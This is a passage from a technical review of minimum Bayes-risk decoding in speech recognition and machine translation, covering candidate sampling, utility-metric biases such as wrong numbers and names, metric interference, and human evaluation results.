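MBR can also do little if the model keeps producing the same output. Jinnai tried it on Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recogniser that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC). CTC models predict a symbol or a blank for each short frame of a recording, and the transcript is what remains after merging repeated symbols and dropping the blanks. Jinnai found the model's predictions so sharply peaked that random sampling returned the greedy transcript. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, produced variety only at levels that severely damaged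 the transcripts.

In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (June 2026), Novosad obtained more varied candidates from a different CTC model by sampling from a lattice, a graph that stores many possible transcripts compactly. On 2,864 of the harder LibriSpeech recordings, greedy decoding had a word error rate of 6.02 percent. Choosing the best of 16 candidates would have lowered it to 4.44 percent, and the best of 128 to 3.53 percent, so the oracle gap grew from 1.58 to 2.49 points.

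The candidates therefore included better transcripts, but Novosad could not identify them using the CTC model's own probabilities and internal features. None of the eleven scoring methods tested on 16 candidates, including MBR, was significantly better than greedy decoding. Ranking became harder in larger pools, as the rank correlation between a candidate's CTC probability and its word error rate weakened from −0.35 with 16 candidates to −0.27 with 128.

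In these experiments, each pseudo-reference is weighted by the probability the model gives it. The greedy transcript is usually so probable that it dominates the average. Even with 128 candidates, MBR chose something other than the greedy transcript for only 11 of the 2,864 recordings, or 0.4 percent. With equal weights, it did so for 15.4 percent, though the transcripts it chose were not necessarily better.

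Information from outside the speech model did help. Novosad used RoBERTa, a language model trained on written text, to score how plausible each candidate was as English, and turned those scores into the weights. With 128 candidates and character errors as the loss, the word error rate on a separate test set fell from 5.96 to 5.42 percent. The same settings gave significant improvements in 11 of 13 combinations of model, type of speech and noise level. The two exceptions were a set of recordings for which greedy decoding had already found the best available candidate 91.5 percent of the time, and very noisy speech, where the candidates were poor.

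Weighting the candidates by plausibility means the selected transcript has to agree with those that read well. This helps when the recogniser has produced nonsense, but it could do harm when a speaker said something unusual and the candidates that read well are wrong.

*Goodness-of-pronunciation without phoneme time alignment* (2026) includes a related test on Whisper with candidates from beam search. The accuracy of the most probable transcript stopped improving at a beam width of 100. A word-by-word vote over all the candidates was more accurate and kept improving up to a width of 200, the largest tested. Unlike MBR selection, this vote can combine words from several transcripts.

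### The mode in translation

Translation models usually spread their probability much more widely than speech recognisers do. Eikema and Aziz (2020) measured how much of a model's probability 1,000 random samples covered. The average was between 6.9 and 9.1 percent for news text in English and German, and below 1 percent for the Nepali and Sinhala test sets. They concluded that the mode has so little of the probability that it is "essentially arbitrary".

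The samples as a group were more informative. On sentences similar to the training data, their lengths and word statistics were fairly close to those of human translations, while beam search output differed more and was usually too short. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts that the mode is inadequate but gives a different reason. It examines what causes bad modes and whether methods that look for the mode can still be useful.

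Eikema and Aziz then tried MBR with only 30 samples. They used METEOR, a metric based on matching words, both as the utility and to evaluate the results.

| Test sets | Single sample | Beam search | MBR | Best of the 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, to and from English | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

MBR scored lower than beam search on German, even though it selected translations using the same metric that judged them. It scored higher on Nepali and Sinhala, where the models had little training data and their probability was most spread out. Even there, the advantage depended on how the baseline model had been trained. With label smoothing, a common training adjustment that discourages overconfidence, beam search scored 25.9, almost as high as MBR.

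### Larger batches and separate sets

In machine translation, widening the beam in beam search finds more probable translations, but past a certain width they get worse, a problem known as the beam search curse. Eikema and Aziz tested in their next paper whether MBR has a similar problem, using BEER, a trained non-neural metric, as the utility and BLEU as a check. Both scores rose steadily as they enlarged a shared batch from 30 to 405 samples.

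They then separately varied the number of candidates, from 210 to 1,005, and the number of pseudo-references, from 10 to 200. As theory predicts, adding candidates continued to help beyond 405, while adding pseudo-references had diminishing returns. Very small sets of pseudo-references gave noticeably worse translations and more variable results.

Candidates and pseudo-references also need to be generated differently. Beam search and nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable words, both produce good candidates. But their outputs distort the estimate of expected utility when used as pseudo-references, because they leave out much of what the model might produce. Eikema and Aziz suspect this is why Shu and Nakayama, who used beam search for both sets in 2017, had to limit the number of candidates to keep MBR effective.

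Eikema and Aziz developed a faster version of MBR that discards weak candidates with a simple word-overlap score before applying BEER. On an English-to-German test set with three human translations of each sentence, it beat beam search on BEER, the metric it maximised, by 64.5 to 63.7, but scored slightly lower on BLEU, at 42.8 against 43.0. For translation into Romanian and Nepali, a version with a larger mix of candidates beat beam search on both metrics.

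### Removing improbable words

Random sampling sometimes picks tokens (words or parts of words) to which the model assigns a very low probability. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) shows the next-token probabilities at one point in a German translation. All but five of the 32,000 tokens had a probability below 0.02, but together those improbable tokens had 21.4 percent of the probability. Sampling would therefore choose one of them about one time in five at that point, and a long sentence gives it many more chances to do so.

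Epsilon sampling excludes every token whose probability is below a fixed threshold and samples from the rest. Nucleus and top-k sampling remove unlikely tokens less reliably. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, and in one example it needed almost 400 tokens to reach 90 percent. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, no matter how many are likely.

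Freitag and colleagues used batches of up to 1,024 samples as both candidates and pseudo-references. They used BLEURT both as the utility and to choose their settings. Low temperatures worked best with small batches, since there were few translations to choose from and most of them had to be good. Higher temperatures scored better with large batches, because there was a wider range to choose from.

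But some of that advantage was an artefact of BLEURT. With 1,024 English-to-German samples and a threshold of 0.02, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased BLEURT from 78.6 to 79.6. However, COMET fell from 61.9 to 60.0 and BLEU from 34.7 to 27.5, and professional translators rated the results worse. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the high temperature allowed selection to exploit weaknesses in BLEURT. Theory predicts this effect when selection pressure rises.

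Epsilon sampling probably helps by removing errors before selection. In the German-to-English examples that Freitag and colleagues present, every major error that the translators marked contained at least one token with a probability below 0.02. A probability threshold may also exclude correct but rare wording, such as an unusual name or an exact technical term, and then no candidate will contain it.

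### Samples that resemble human translations

Ohashi, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *On the True Distribution Approximation of Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding*, looked for a practical way to measure how closely a model's samples resemble human translations. They used 100 candidates and 100 pseudo-references throughout and varied only the sampling method. COMET was both the utility function and the evaluation metric. Their systems translated between English and either German or Russian.

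Epsilon sampling produced the best candidates in all four language directions, as measured by the highest COMET score in each batch. With those candidates fixed, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 produced the best pseudo-references and beam search the worst. For English to Russian, MBR scored 88.6 with pseudo-references from nucleus sampling and 87.8 with those from beam search. Beam search without MBR scored 85.7.

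With the best pseudo-references, MBR closed 39 to 65 percent of the gap between beam search and the best candidate in the batch. That is a larger share than in Jinnai's speech experiments, but COMET both selected and scored these translations, so the figures probably overstate the improvement.

To explain the differences between sampling methods, Ohashi and colleagues measured how much of an outlier each human translation was among the pseudo-references. They represented each translation by the utilities it gave to the candidates, then measured the human translation's distance from its nearest neighbours. Sampling methods that made the human translation less of an outlier generally led to better MBR results. With the 25 nearest neighbours, the rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.94. The average probability of the samples, which earlier work had suggested as an explanation, gave correlations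 between 0.29 and 0.87.

Each correlation is based on only six sampling settings, and it drops sharply when the measure uses all 100 pseudo-references instead of the nearest 25. The result still supports the assumption that MBR works better when samples resemble human translations. It also suggests that some pseudo-references can be far from any human translation without doing much harm.

### Up to 1,024 candidates with a quality score

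Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, increased the number of candidates from 1 to 1,024. They used best-of-N selection with COMETKiwi, a quality estimation metric that needs no pseudo-references, so their results show the effect of a larger pool when selection doesn't reward agreement among candidates. They tested five sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 and judged the translations with several other metrics.

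For six pairs of widely used languages, the learned metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates. BLEU and chrF++, which count matching words and characters, peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. In translation from English to Chinese with the 7-billion-parameter model, the learned metric XCOMET rose from 73.6 with one candidate to 77.0 with 8 and 79.1 with 1,024, while BLEU rose from 35.2 to 35.8 and then fell to 35.4. In a small human evaluation of English-to-Japanese translations, annotators agreed with the learned metrics, scoring the 1,024-candidate translations much higher than single samples.

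For English to Icelandic, the learned metrics again rose steadily, but chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that many of the selected translations mixed in text from other languages. For one sentence, the COMETKiwi score rose from 0.30 with a single candidate to 0.80 with 1,024, though the selected translation was almost entirely in Chinese. Learned metrics that used a human Icelandic translation as a reference did not reveal the problem either.

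MBR would compare the Chinese sentence with the other samples, which might lower its score if most of them were in Icelandic. But MBR might still select it if the utility were a multilingual metric that scores a Chinese sentence as close to an Icelandic one with the same meaning. Tan and colleagues did not test MBR.

### Changing the weights instead of the pool

In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (July 2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe kept the pool fixed and changed how its members count. For each sentence they drew 256 translations and used them as both candidates and pseudo-references. Their motivation was that many metrics are asymmetric, but ordinary MBR uses them in only one direction.

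Sakai and colleagues rewrite the contribution of each pair of candidate and pseudo-reference as a product of four factors. Two are the pair's normalised scores, one in each direction. The other two are "priors", one for the candidate and one for the pseudo-reference. A pseudo-reference's prior is its share of all the utility in the batch, so it is high for a translation that resembles many candidates. They then raise each factor to an adjustable power to change its influence.

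When BLEU or BERTScore, a metric based on word embeddings, was the utility, results improved steadily as the pseudo-reference's prior gained influence. Giving the prior more influence strengthens the pull toward the centre, because central pseudo-references count for more. The improvement was less consistent with COMET and chrF. The best settings depended more on the metric than on the task, and experiments on summaries and image captions showed similar patterns.

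Weights tuned on a 2022 English-to-German test set raised the chrF score on the 2023 set only slightly, from 50.05 to 50.18. The experiments used each metric both to select translations and to score them, so they do not show whether readers would notice any improvement.

### Away from the mode, toward a centre

Freitag and colleagues also report the average log-probability of each kind of translation under the model. Values closer to zero mean that the model assigns the text a higher probability.

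| Translation | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −5.4 | −7.6 | −4.7 | −10.5 |
| MBR with epsilon sampling, temperature 1 | −10.8 | −13.4 | −6.9 | −18.3 |
| MBR with plain random sampling | −15.0 | −20.0 | −8.7 | −24.2 |
| Human translation | −30.6 | −54.2 | −26.7 | −53.1 |

MBR selects the output at the centre of the samples. It avoids the mode in the sense that it does not score an output by its own probability, but how far the centre lies from the mode depends on the model. The two almost always coincided in Novosad's CTC experiments. In translation they can be far apart because the probability is spread over so many wordings.

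Choosing the most central candidate can lead to some of the same faults as choosing the most probable one. Eikema and Aziz cite a 2021 study by Müller and Sennrich, who found that MBR translations were still biased toward short sentences and common words. The bias was weaker than in beam search output, and its strength depended on the utility.

Human translations are further from the mode than any of the MBR selections, but selections further from the mode can still be worse. At a temperature of 2, MBR selected German translations with an average log-probability of −20.5. This was closer to the human figure than at a temperature of 1, but the professional translators rated the translations worse.

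## Tests for errors that the utility overlooks

Researchers have tested whether MBR hides or amplifies particular mistakes by counting them in the translations it selects. They have also compared scores from the metric used for selection with scores from other metrics.

### Length, common words and copied sentences

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether MBR fixes known faults of beam search, such as translations that are too short. Their utilities were formulas that match words or characters. One of them, chrF, has a setting that shifts its emphasis between precision (how much of the candidate's text also appears in the reference) and recall (how much of the reference's text also appears in the candidate). The table gives the average length in tokens of translations from German to French.

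| Translation | Average length |
|---|---|
| Human reference | 20.19 |
| Random sample | 19.99 |
| Beam search, adjusted for length | 19.62 |
| MBR with BLEU | 19.55 |
| MBR with chrF, emphasis on precision | 18.02 |
| MBR with chrF, emphasis on recall | 20.89 |

The random samples were close to the right length, so the errors in length came from the utility. A short candidate scores well on precision because it contains little that could fail to match, and a long one scores well on recall. MBR with BLEU or the precision-weighted chrF clearly amplified the bias, selecting translations shorter than the samples it chose from. Müller and Sennrich tried to remove the bias by scoring each pair in both directions and combining the two scores, but the selected translations were still too short.

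The bias toward common words also comes from the utility. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate that contains it matches few pseudo-references. Selecting by consensus is therefore expected to lose rare content.

MBR was much better than beam search at avoiding outputs unlike the other samples. Müller and Sennrich replaced some of the translations in the training data with copies of the source sentence. When about 10 percent of the training examples were copies, beam search produced copies around 50 percent of the time and MBR less than 10 percent. A copy has little in common with real translations, so its average utility was low. This protection would presumably disappear if most of the samples were copies.

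A similar effect appeared when a system trained on medical texts translated other material, such as laws and subtitles. MBR reduced hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source) and scored higher than beam search on two of the four unfamiliar kinds of text, but not on medical text.

### Wrong numbers and names

If MBR takes on the faults of its utility, its selections can reveal unknown faults. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used MBR this way to test COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 100 translations of each of about 2,000 news sentences, half from German to English and half from English to German, then selected from them separately with BLEU, chrF++ and two versions of COMET. The 2020 version of COMET predicts overall quality ratings, while the 2021 version predicts scores under MQM, a scheme in which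 human annotators mark each error by type and severity.

One German sentence said that a musician called Green left a band in 1970. MBR with chrF++ selected a translation with the right year, but MBR with COMET selected one with 1980. For another sentence, MBR with COMET selected a translation that misspelled the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene".

Amrhein and Sennrich counted such errors with a program that compared the numbers in each selected translation with those in the source. They checked the mismatches by hand because some are harmless, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". The program compared names with those in a human translation. The match scores below are F1 scores, which reach 100 when all the numbers or names agree.

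| Method | Genuine number errors | Number match, into English / German | Name match, into English / German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | not counted | 95.9 / 95.7 | 71.6 / 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 4.4% | 93.9 / 91.4 | 65.1 / 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 4.6% | 91.2 / 93.4 | 67.6 / 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 | 7.2% | 90.3 / 89.1 | 65.3 / 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 | 16.6% | 82.4 / 77.1 | 58.2 / 53.3 |

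The name scores look low partly because names have several acceptable forms. Even two human translations matched each other at only 73.7 and 77.7.

Selection with COMET produced more errors of both kinds than beam search did. Some of that gap comes from using random samples, which are generally rougher than beam search output, and the selections made with BLEU and chrF++ also matched less well than beam search output. But all the utilities chose from samples of the same models, so the difference between 4.4 and 16.6 percent is due to the utility. Amrhein and Sennrich did not count errors in the random samples themselves, so it is unclear whether COMET made wrong numbers more common than in the batch or merely failed to filter them out.

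In the observed cases, most of the samples contained the right number or name. A majority vote on the year alone would have chosen the correct year, 1970. But MBR selection compares whole sentences, so a candidate with the wrong year can win because of its wording.

### The cost of one wrong digit

Amrhein and Sennrich next measured how much COMET penalises each kind of error, which they called an MBR-based sensitivity analysis. They took a human translation, changed one detail, and averaged each version's scores against the same 100 samples. The difference between the two averages is COMET's penalty for the change. They altered digits in numbers and letters in names, or replaced the whole number or name. For comparison, they made the same changes to ordinary nouns.

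| Average penalty for changing | COMET 2020 | COMET 2020, human references | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a number | 0.037 | 0.068 | 1.69 | 1.32 |
| a name | 0.068 | 0.123 | 1.70 | 2.31 |
| an ordinary noun | 0.232 | 0.360 | 1.05 | 1.41 |

The metrics use different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable. COMET penalised a changed noun about six times as much as a changed number. BLEU penalised the number more, and chrF++ penalised the two about equally.

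Replacing a single digit in an English translation lowered its COMET score by 0.024, while the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average. An ordinary difference in wording can therefore outweigh a wrong year, even if every pseudo-reference has the right one. COMET created the same kind of false consensus as in the bridge example, where "three weeks" supported "thirty weeks".

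Using machine translations as references might have caused the fault, so Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the analysis with human references, this time altering beam search translations. All the penalties rose, but those for changing numbers were still far smaller than those for changing nouns. They also selected the sample closest to the human references instead of the one closest to the other samples. For the 2021 version of COMET, the number match rose from 82.4 to 91.4 into English and from 77.1 to 86.0 into German, so noisy pseudo-references had caused much of that version's error. The number match hardly changed for the 2020 version, so its errors came mainly from the metric itself.

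### Retraining COMET

Human-rated translations with wrong numbers may have been too rare in COMET's training data. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples with altered numbers or names to the original 640,000 and lowered the human rating of each altered example by a fixed amount.

With the largest reduction, the average penalty for changing a number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, slightly more than the penalty for a noun. Replacing a single digit still drew a smaller penalty than replacing a letter in a noun. When Amrhein and Sennrich used the retrained metric for MBR, the number match improved from 90.3 to 92.7 for translation into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for translation into German, but it stayed below that of BLEU in both directions. Adding more altered examples did not help. They suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very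 similar ways, which further training cannot easily undo.

Retraining changed COMET's correlation with human ratings of translation systems by no more than 0.006 on average. This correlation is the usual test of a metric, and it showed almost no sign of either the fault or the repair. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, make the more general criticism that correlations averaged over large test sets do not reveal a metric's particular weaknesses.

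Another approach is to give a learned metric some of the information that word-matching formulas use. *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) added sentence-level features and word-level tags during training. The resulting metrics penalised critical errors more reliably and correlated better with human judgements.

### Newer metrics

At least one newer metric is much better at detecting wrong numbers. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a metric that marks individual errors as well as scoring the whole translation. In tests with artificial errors, it detected wrong numbers and negation errors most easily. Wrong numbers, wrong names and negation errors typically lowered its score by about 20 points, on a scale usually reported out of 100.

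The size of that drop matters because scoring the correct version higher is not enough. In a 2021 test, the older COMET usually scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers, but it still favored wrong numbers when the translations also differed in other ways. A 20-point drop would be much harder to offset with better wording. The *xCOMET* test used artificially damaged translations, though, and counting the errors in MBR selections made with the metric would give more direct evidence. Older versions of COMET are also still used for MBR.

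Other blind spots have been harder to remove. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) tests metrics on 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, covering 68 kinds of error. Each example pairs a good translation with an incorrect one, and a metric passes if it scores the good one higher. Results can range from −1, if the metric always prefers the incorrect translation, to 1, if it never does.

In *ACES* (2023), a follow-up that tested later metrics, the 2022 version of COMET scored only 0.08 on translations into the wrong language, while the much simpler chrF scored 0.69. COMETKiwi scored −0.31, which means it usually rated the translation in the wrong language above the correct one. This agrees with the best-of-N experiment in which COMETKiwi selected a Chinese sentence as a translation into Icelandic. On mistranslations the order was reversed, with 0.61 for COMETKiwi, 0.40 for COMET and 0.16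 for chrF.

More recent work describes further weaknesses:

- Quality estimation metrics often give high scores to translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text, according to a test described by Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*.
- *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) found that translations with good scores from a reference-free COMET could still make one person or thing look like several, for example by switching between masculine and feminine nouns.
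- *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that even strong metrics may have difficulty with names, dates and units of measurement.

Counting errors directly avoids relying on the overall score. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2024) introduces a metric for names that checks each translation against a hand-compiled list of accepted forms.

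### Metric interference

Metric interference occurs when a metric that was used to shape a model's outputs is also used to grade them. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR, and indirect when it is used earlier to shape the model, for instance by selecting its training data.

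For each sentence, they drew 20 translations from Tower-v2, a language model specialised for translation, and applied MBR with different utilities. These are the results for English-to-Chinese translation. MetricX is an error score, so lower is better.

| Method | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
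| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |

Each utility gave the highest score to its own selections. According to an earlier study of how metric scores relate to human preferences, a COMET gain of more than one point would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90 percent of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is probably too high when COMET also selected the translations.

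The fall in chrF also occurred with 50 candidates, with a model ten times larger, and in the three other language directions tested. The disagreement between COMET and BLEURT was not robust, since selecting with COMET left BLEURT almost unchanged with 50 candidates or the larger model and raised it in the other language directions.

COMET and chrF disagreed about whether selection had improved the translation on roughly a third of sentences, and these sentences caused the disagreement in the averages. The two metrics often disagree even without interference. When Pombal and colleagues compared greedy translations from the large and small models, the metrics agreed on just over 70 percent of sentences, against about 63 percent under MBR. Interference also changed the direction of the disagreements, many more of which favoured COMET. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points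 on average.

With a language model as the judge, MBR still raised the judge's own score while other metrics fell. In Chinese-to-English translation, MBR with Prometheus 2 raised that judge's score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. The same pattern appeared with a second judge, InstructScore.

Metric interference inflates the score, which makes it hard to tell how much the translations have really improved. It affected the 2024 round of WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. A version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human raters.

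### Whether a fall in chrF shows harm

The fall in chrF alone does not show that the translations got worse. Formulas like chrF score good paraphrases too low, so selecting with COMET could produce translations that are just as good but less like the reference. The improvement in MetricX fits this explanation, although MetricX is also a learned metric and may share some of COMET's errors. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that such formulas may be biased against a learned metric's choices, but they did not measure how much of the fall comes from this bias.

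The chrF score is also worth considering, because it does not automatically fall whenever a learned metric has influenced the output. When Pombal and colleagues used COMETKiwi to choose training data, the resulting models scored higher on chrF than models trained on random data in all four language directions.

Human ratings from the 2025 WMT competition further support chrF. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric's comparisons of translation systems agreed with human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They then repeated this with only the systems unlikely to have been tuned on a metric.

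| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Without the tuned systems, COMET did almost as well as chrF, as one would expect if tuning had inflated those systems' COMET scores. But the tuned and untuned systems may differ in other ways, and the 2025 texts were longer and harder than usual. chrF also depended much more than COMET on the quality of the references. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.152 lower in language pairs with poor references than in pairs with good ones, compared with a difference of 0.043 for COMET.

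The number test does not depend on chrF in this way, because "1980" is not a paraphrase of "1970" and the manual check had already removed alternative ways of writing the same number.

### Why a second metric may not help

The usual advice is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. This removes the inflation only if the two metrics make different mistakes. Many learned metrics are similar networks trained on similar human ratings, so if COMET overrates a translation, BLEURT probably does too.

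In the simple model of selection used earlier, suppose that quality and error vary equally and that MBR picks the best-scoring of 20 candidates. The selected translation's true quality is 1.3 standard deviations above average, but the metric used to select it shows a lead of 2.6. A second metric with unrelated errors would show the correct 1.3. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first metric, it would show 2.0, which is still about 50 percent too large.

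Overall correlation with the first metric is an unreliable way to choose the second. Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT, and 0.67 between COMET and chrF. Metrics can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and correlation counts both kinds of agreement. Only the shared mistakes distort the evaluation, and measuring them requires human ratings or another independent check.

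### Correcting the scores with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a correction that predicts the score the selecting metric would have given if it had not influenced the output. To correct COMET, they use COMET and several other metrics to score translations that COMET did not select. They then train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other scores. For the translations that MBR selected, they replace the actual COMET score with the model's prediction. If the COMET score has risen much more than the other scores would suggest, the correction removes much of the excess.

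Pombal and colleagues tested MintAdjust against human ratings from the 2024 WMT competition, using comparisons between the Tower-v2 MBR system and its competitors. Averaged over all competitors, MintAdjust's agreement with human judgements was 0.8278, practically the same as COMET's 0.8277. Against only the strongest competitors, it was 0.685, compared with 0.678 for COMET. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from more translation systems reached 0.866 over all competitors, but that result may be optimistic because Pombal and colleagues compared the variants on the same test data.

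The method also has limits that more training data would not remove. Its other metrics may share COMET's errors, in which case their scores rise with COMET's and the excess looks normal. Because it learns to predict COMET scores rather than human ratings, it also reproduces COMET's faults on ordinary translations. Finally, it changes only the score, so if all the metrics overlook a wrong year, the error stays in the translation and the corrected score does not reveal it.

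## Human ratings of the selected translations

Metric interference does not distort human ratings, so they can show whether MBR improves translations. Raters favoured MBR in early studies, but the results were much less favourable once researchers applied it to a large language model.

### Early ratings in favour of MBR

In their 2021 experiments, Freitag and colleagues trained a translation model with 375 million parameters on about 57 million sentence pairs. They drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence of a news test set and applied MBR with several utilities. Nine professional translators then marked errors under MQM. A major error counted as 5 points, most minor errors as 1, and minor punctuation errors as 0.1, so a score of 1 is equivalent to one minor error per sentence.

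| Translation | BLEURT score, into German | MQM, into German | MQM, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 71.6 | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 70.5 | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 71.4 | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 71.6 | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 77.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 79.0 | 1.661 | 0.272 |
| Human translation | 75.6 | 0.388 | 0.447 |

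For translation into German, both versions of BLEURT led to significantly better ratings than beam search. The other utilities, which reward overlap in words, characters or word embeddings, made little difference to the ratings or lowered them. All the scores for translation into English were low, and even the human translation scored badly because it contained critical errors.

Translations into German improved in accuracy as well as style. With the newer BLEURT, major errors of inappropriate terminology fell from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58, omissions from 18 to 7 and awkward phrasing from 66 to 46.

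BLEURT still overrated the translations selected with it. The table's BLEURT scores come from the newer version, which scored the translations selected with it above the human translation, although the translators found more than four times as many weighted errors in them as in the human translation. By the translators' ratings, selecting with BLEURT closed less than a quarter of the gap between beam search and the human translation.

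MBR also failed with a weaker model. Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of 93 million parameters and asked three professional translators to rate the results from 0 to 6. MBR raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger model, the human rating rose from 4.47 to 4.67. The smaller model's samples were apparently too poor to serve as candidates or pseudo-references.

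QE decoding did worse than beam search even with the larger model. Freitag and colleagues applied two versions of COMET-QE to the same 1,000 samples, and the selected translations received ratings of 4.05 and 3.44. Some of these translations had nothing to do with the source sentence. MBR would have compared them with the other samples, and the ratings are good evidence that this comparison gives some protection against bad translations.

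In the later study of epsilon sampling, also led by Freitag, professional translators again rated MBR with BLEURT above beam search, this time in four language directions.

### Mixed results behind a favourable average

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compared more methods on four test sets. Fernandes and colleagues translated news with large models and TED talks with small ones trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs each. Annotators rated each translation from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (a perfect translation).

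MBR chose among 50 candidates with COMET as the utility, while QE decoding chose among 200 with COMET-QE. A third method, tuned reranking, scored each candidate with a weighted combination of four QE metrics and the model's own probability. Fernandes and colleagues set the weights to maximise COMET on separate data. They also tried using tuned reranking to shorten the candidate list before MBR. An asterisk marks ratings significantly better than beam search's.

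| Method | German, large model | Russian, large model | German, small model | French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| QE decoding | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| MBR | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |
| Human translation | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |

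MBR by itself was significantly better than beam search only with the small models. This seems to contradict the small model's failure in the experiments by Freitag and colleagues, but those experiments used unrestricted random samples as candidates. Fernandes and colleagues took the small models' candidates from beam search, which avoids the worst outputs.

For the large models, Fernandes and colleagues also asked annotators to mark errors under MQM, then converted the results to a scale on which 100 means no errors. For Russian, MBR raised the score from 79.78 to 83.65 and reduced major errors from 239 to 182. For German, the score fell from 95.66 to 94.38 and major errors rose from 139 to 161. The German system had won the 2019 WMT competition, so MBR had already failed to improve a strong model's output by 2022.

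QE decoding again showed that a learned metric can be very misleading. For Russian, it raised the COMET score from 0.536 to 0.621, but critical errors rose from 49 to 80. These translations were selected with COMET-QE, a separate metric closely related to COMET.

*RMBR* (2022) made a smaller comparison of utilities. Three annotators ranked four translations of each of 500 German sentences, and the translations selected by MBR with COMET ranked highest. The candidates were 30 beam search outputs, so this pool too contained few very bad translations.

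In October 2026, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues cited the 2022 experiments by Fernandes and colleagues as proof that MBR and QE decoding produce translations closer to human preferences than greedy or beam search does. The experiments support this for tuned combinations of metrics and for MBR with small models, but not for QE decoding with a single metric.

### Gemini and the loss of the human advantage

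In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) made a similar comparison with a large language model. Freitag had also led the favourable 2021 study, so the change in results does not reflect a sceptical new team.

The researchers sampled 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, and selected among them with many different metrics. The baseline was Gemini's greedy translation. Human annotators marked errors under MQM in 400 segments (short passages) for each of six language pairs.

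MBR selection with the automatic metric MetricX reduced the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.656. MetricX predicts scores on a scale like that of MQM, so this fall of 0.92 should mean almost one fewer minor error per segment. That is more than twice the improvement that the translators measured for BLEURT in 2021.

The annotators found no such improvement. No single metric led to translations that were better in general than those from greedy decoding, and in some language pairs the selected translations were significantly worse. Kovacs and colleagues also found that learned metrics overestimated the quality of translations selected with other learned metrics, so evaluating with a second learned metric would not have removed the inflation.

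Selection also changed the types of error. In language pairs with plenty of training data, the selected translations were often more fluent than the greedy ones but less accurate. In these cases, selection made errors of meaning more common than under greedy decoding, as well as hiding existing ones.

In one example, a seller's "not yet" became "out of stock". The phrase is natural English and fits the conversation, so someone who reads only the translation has no reason to doubt it. But the seller meant that something had yet to happen, not that the goods had run out. A buyer who might have waited could go to another shop instead.

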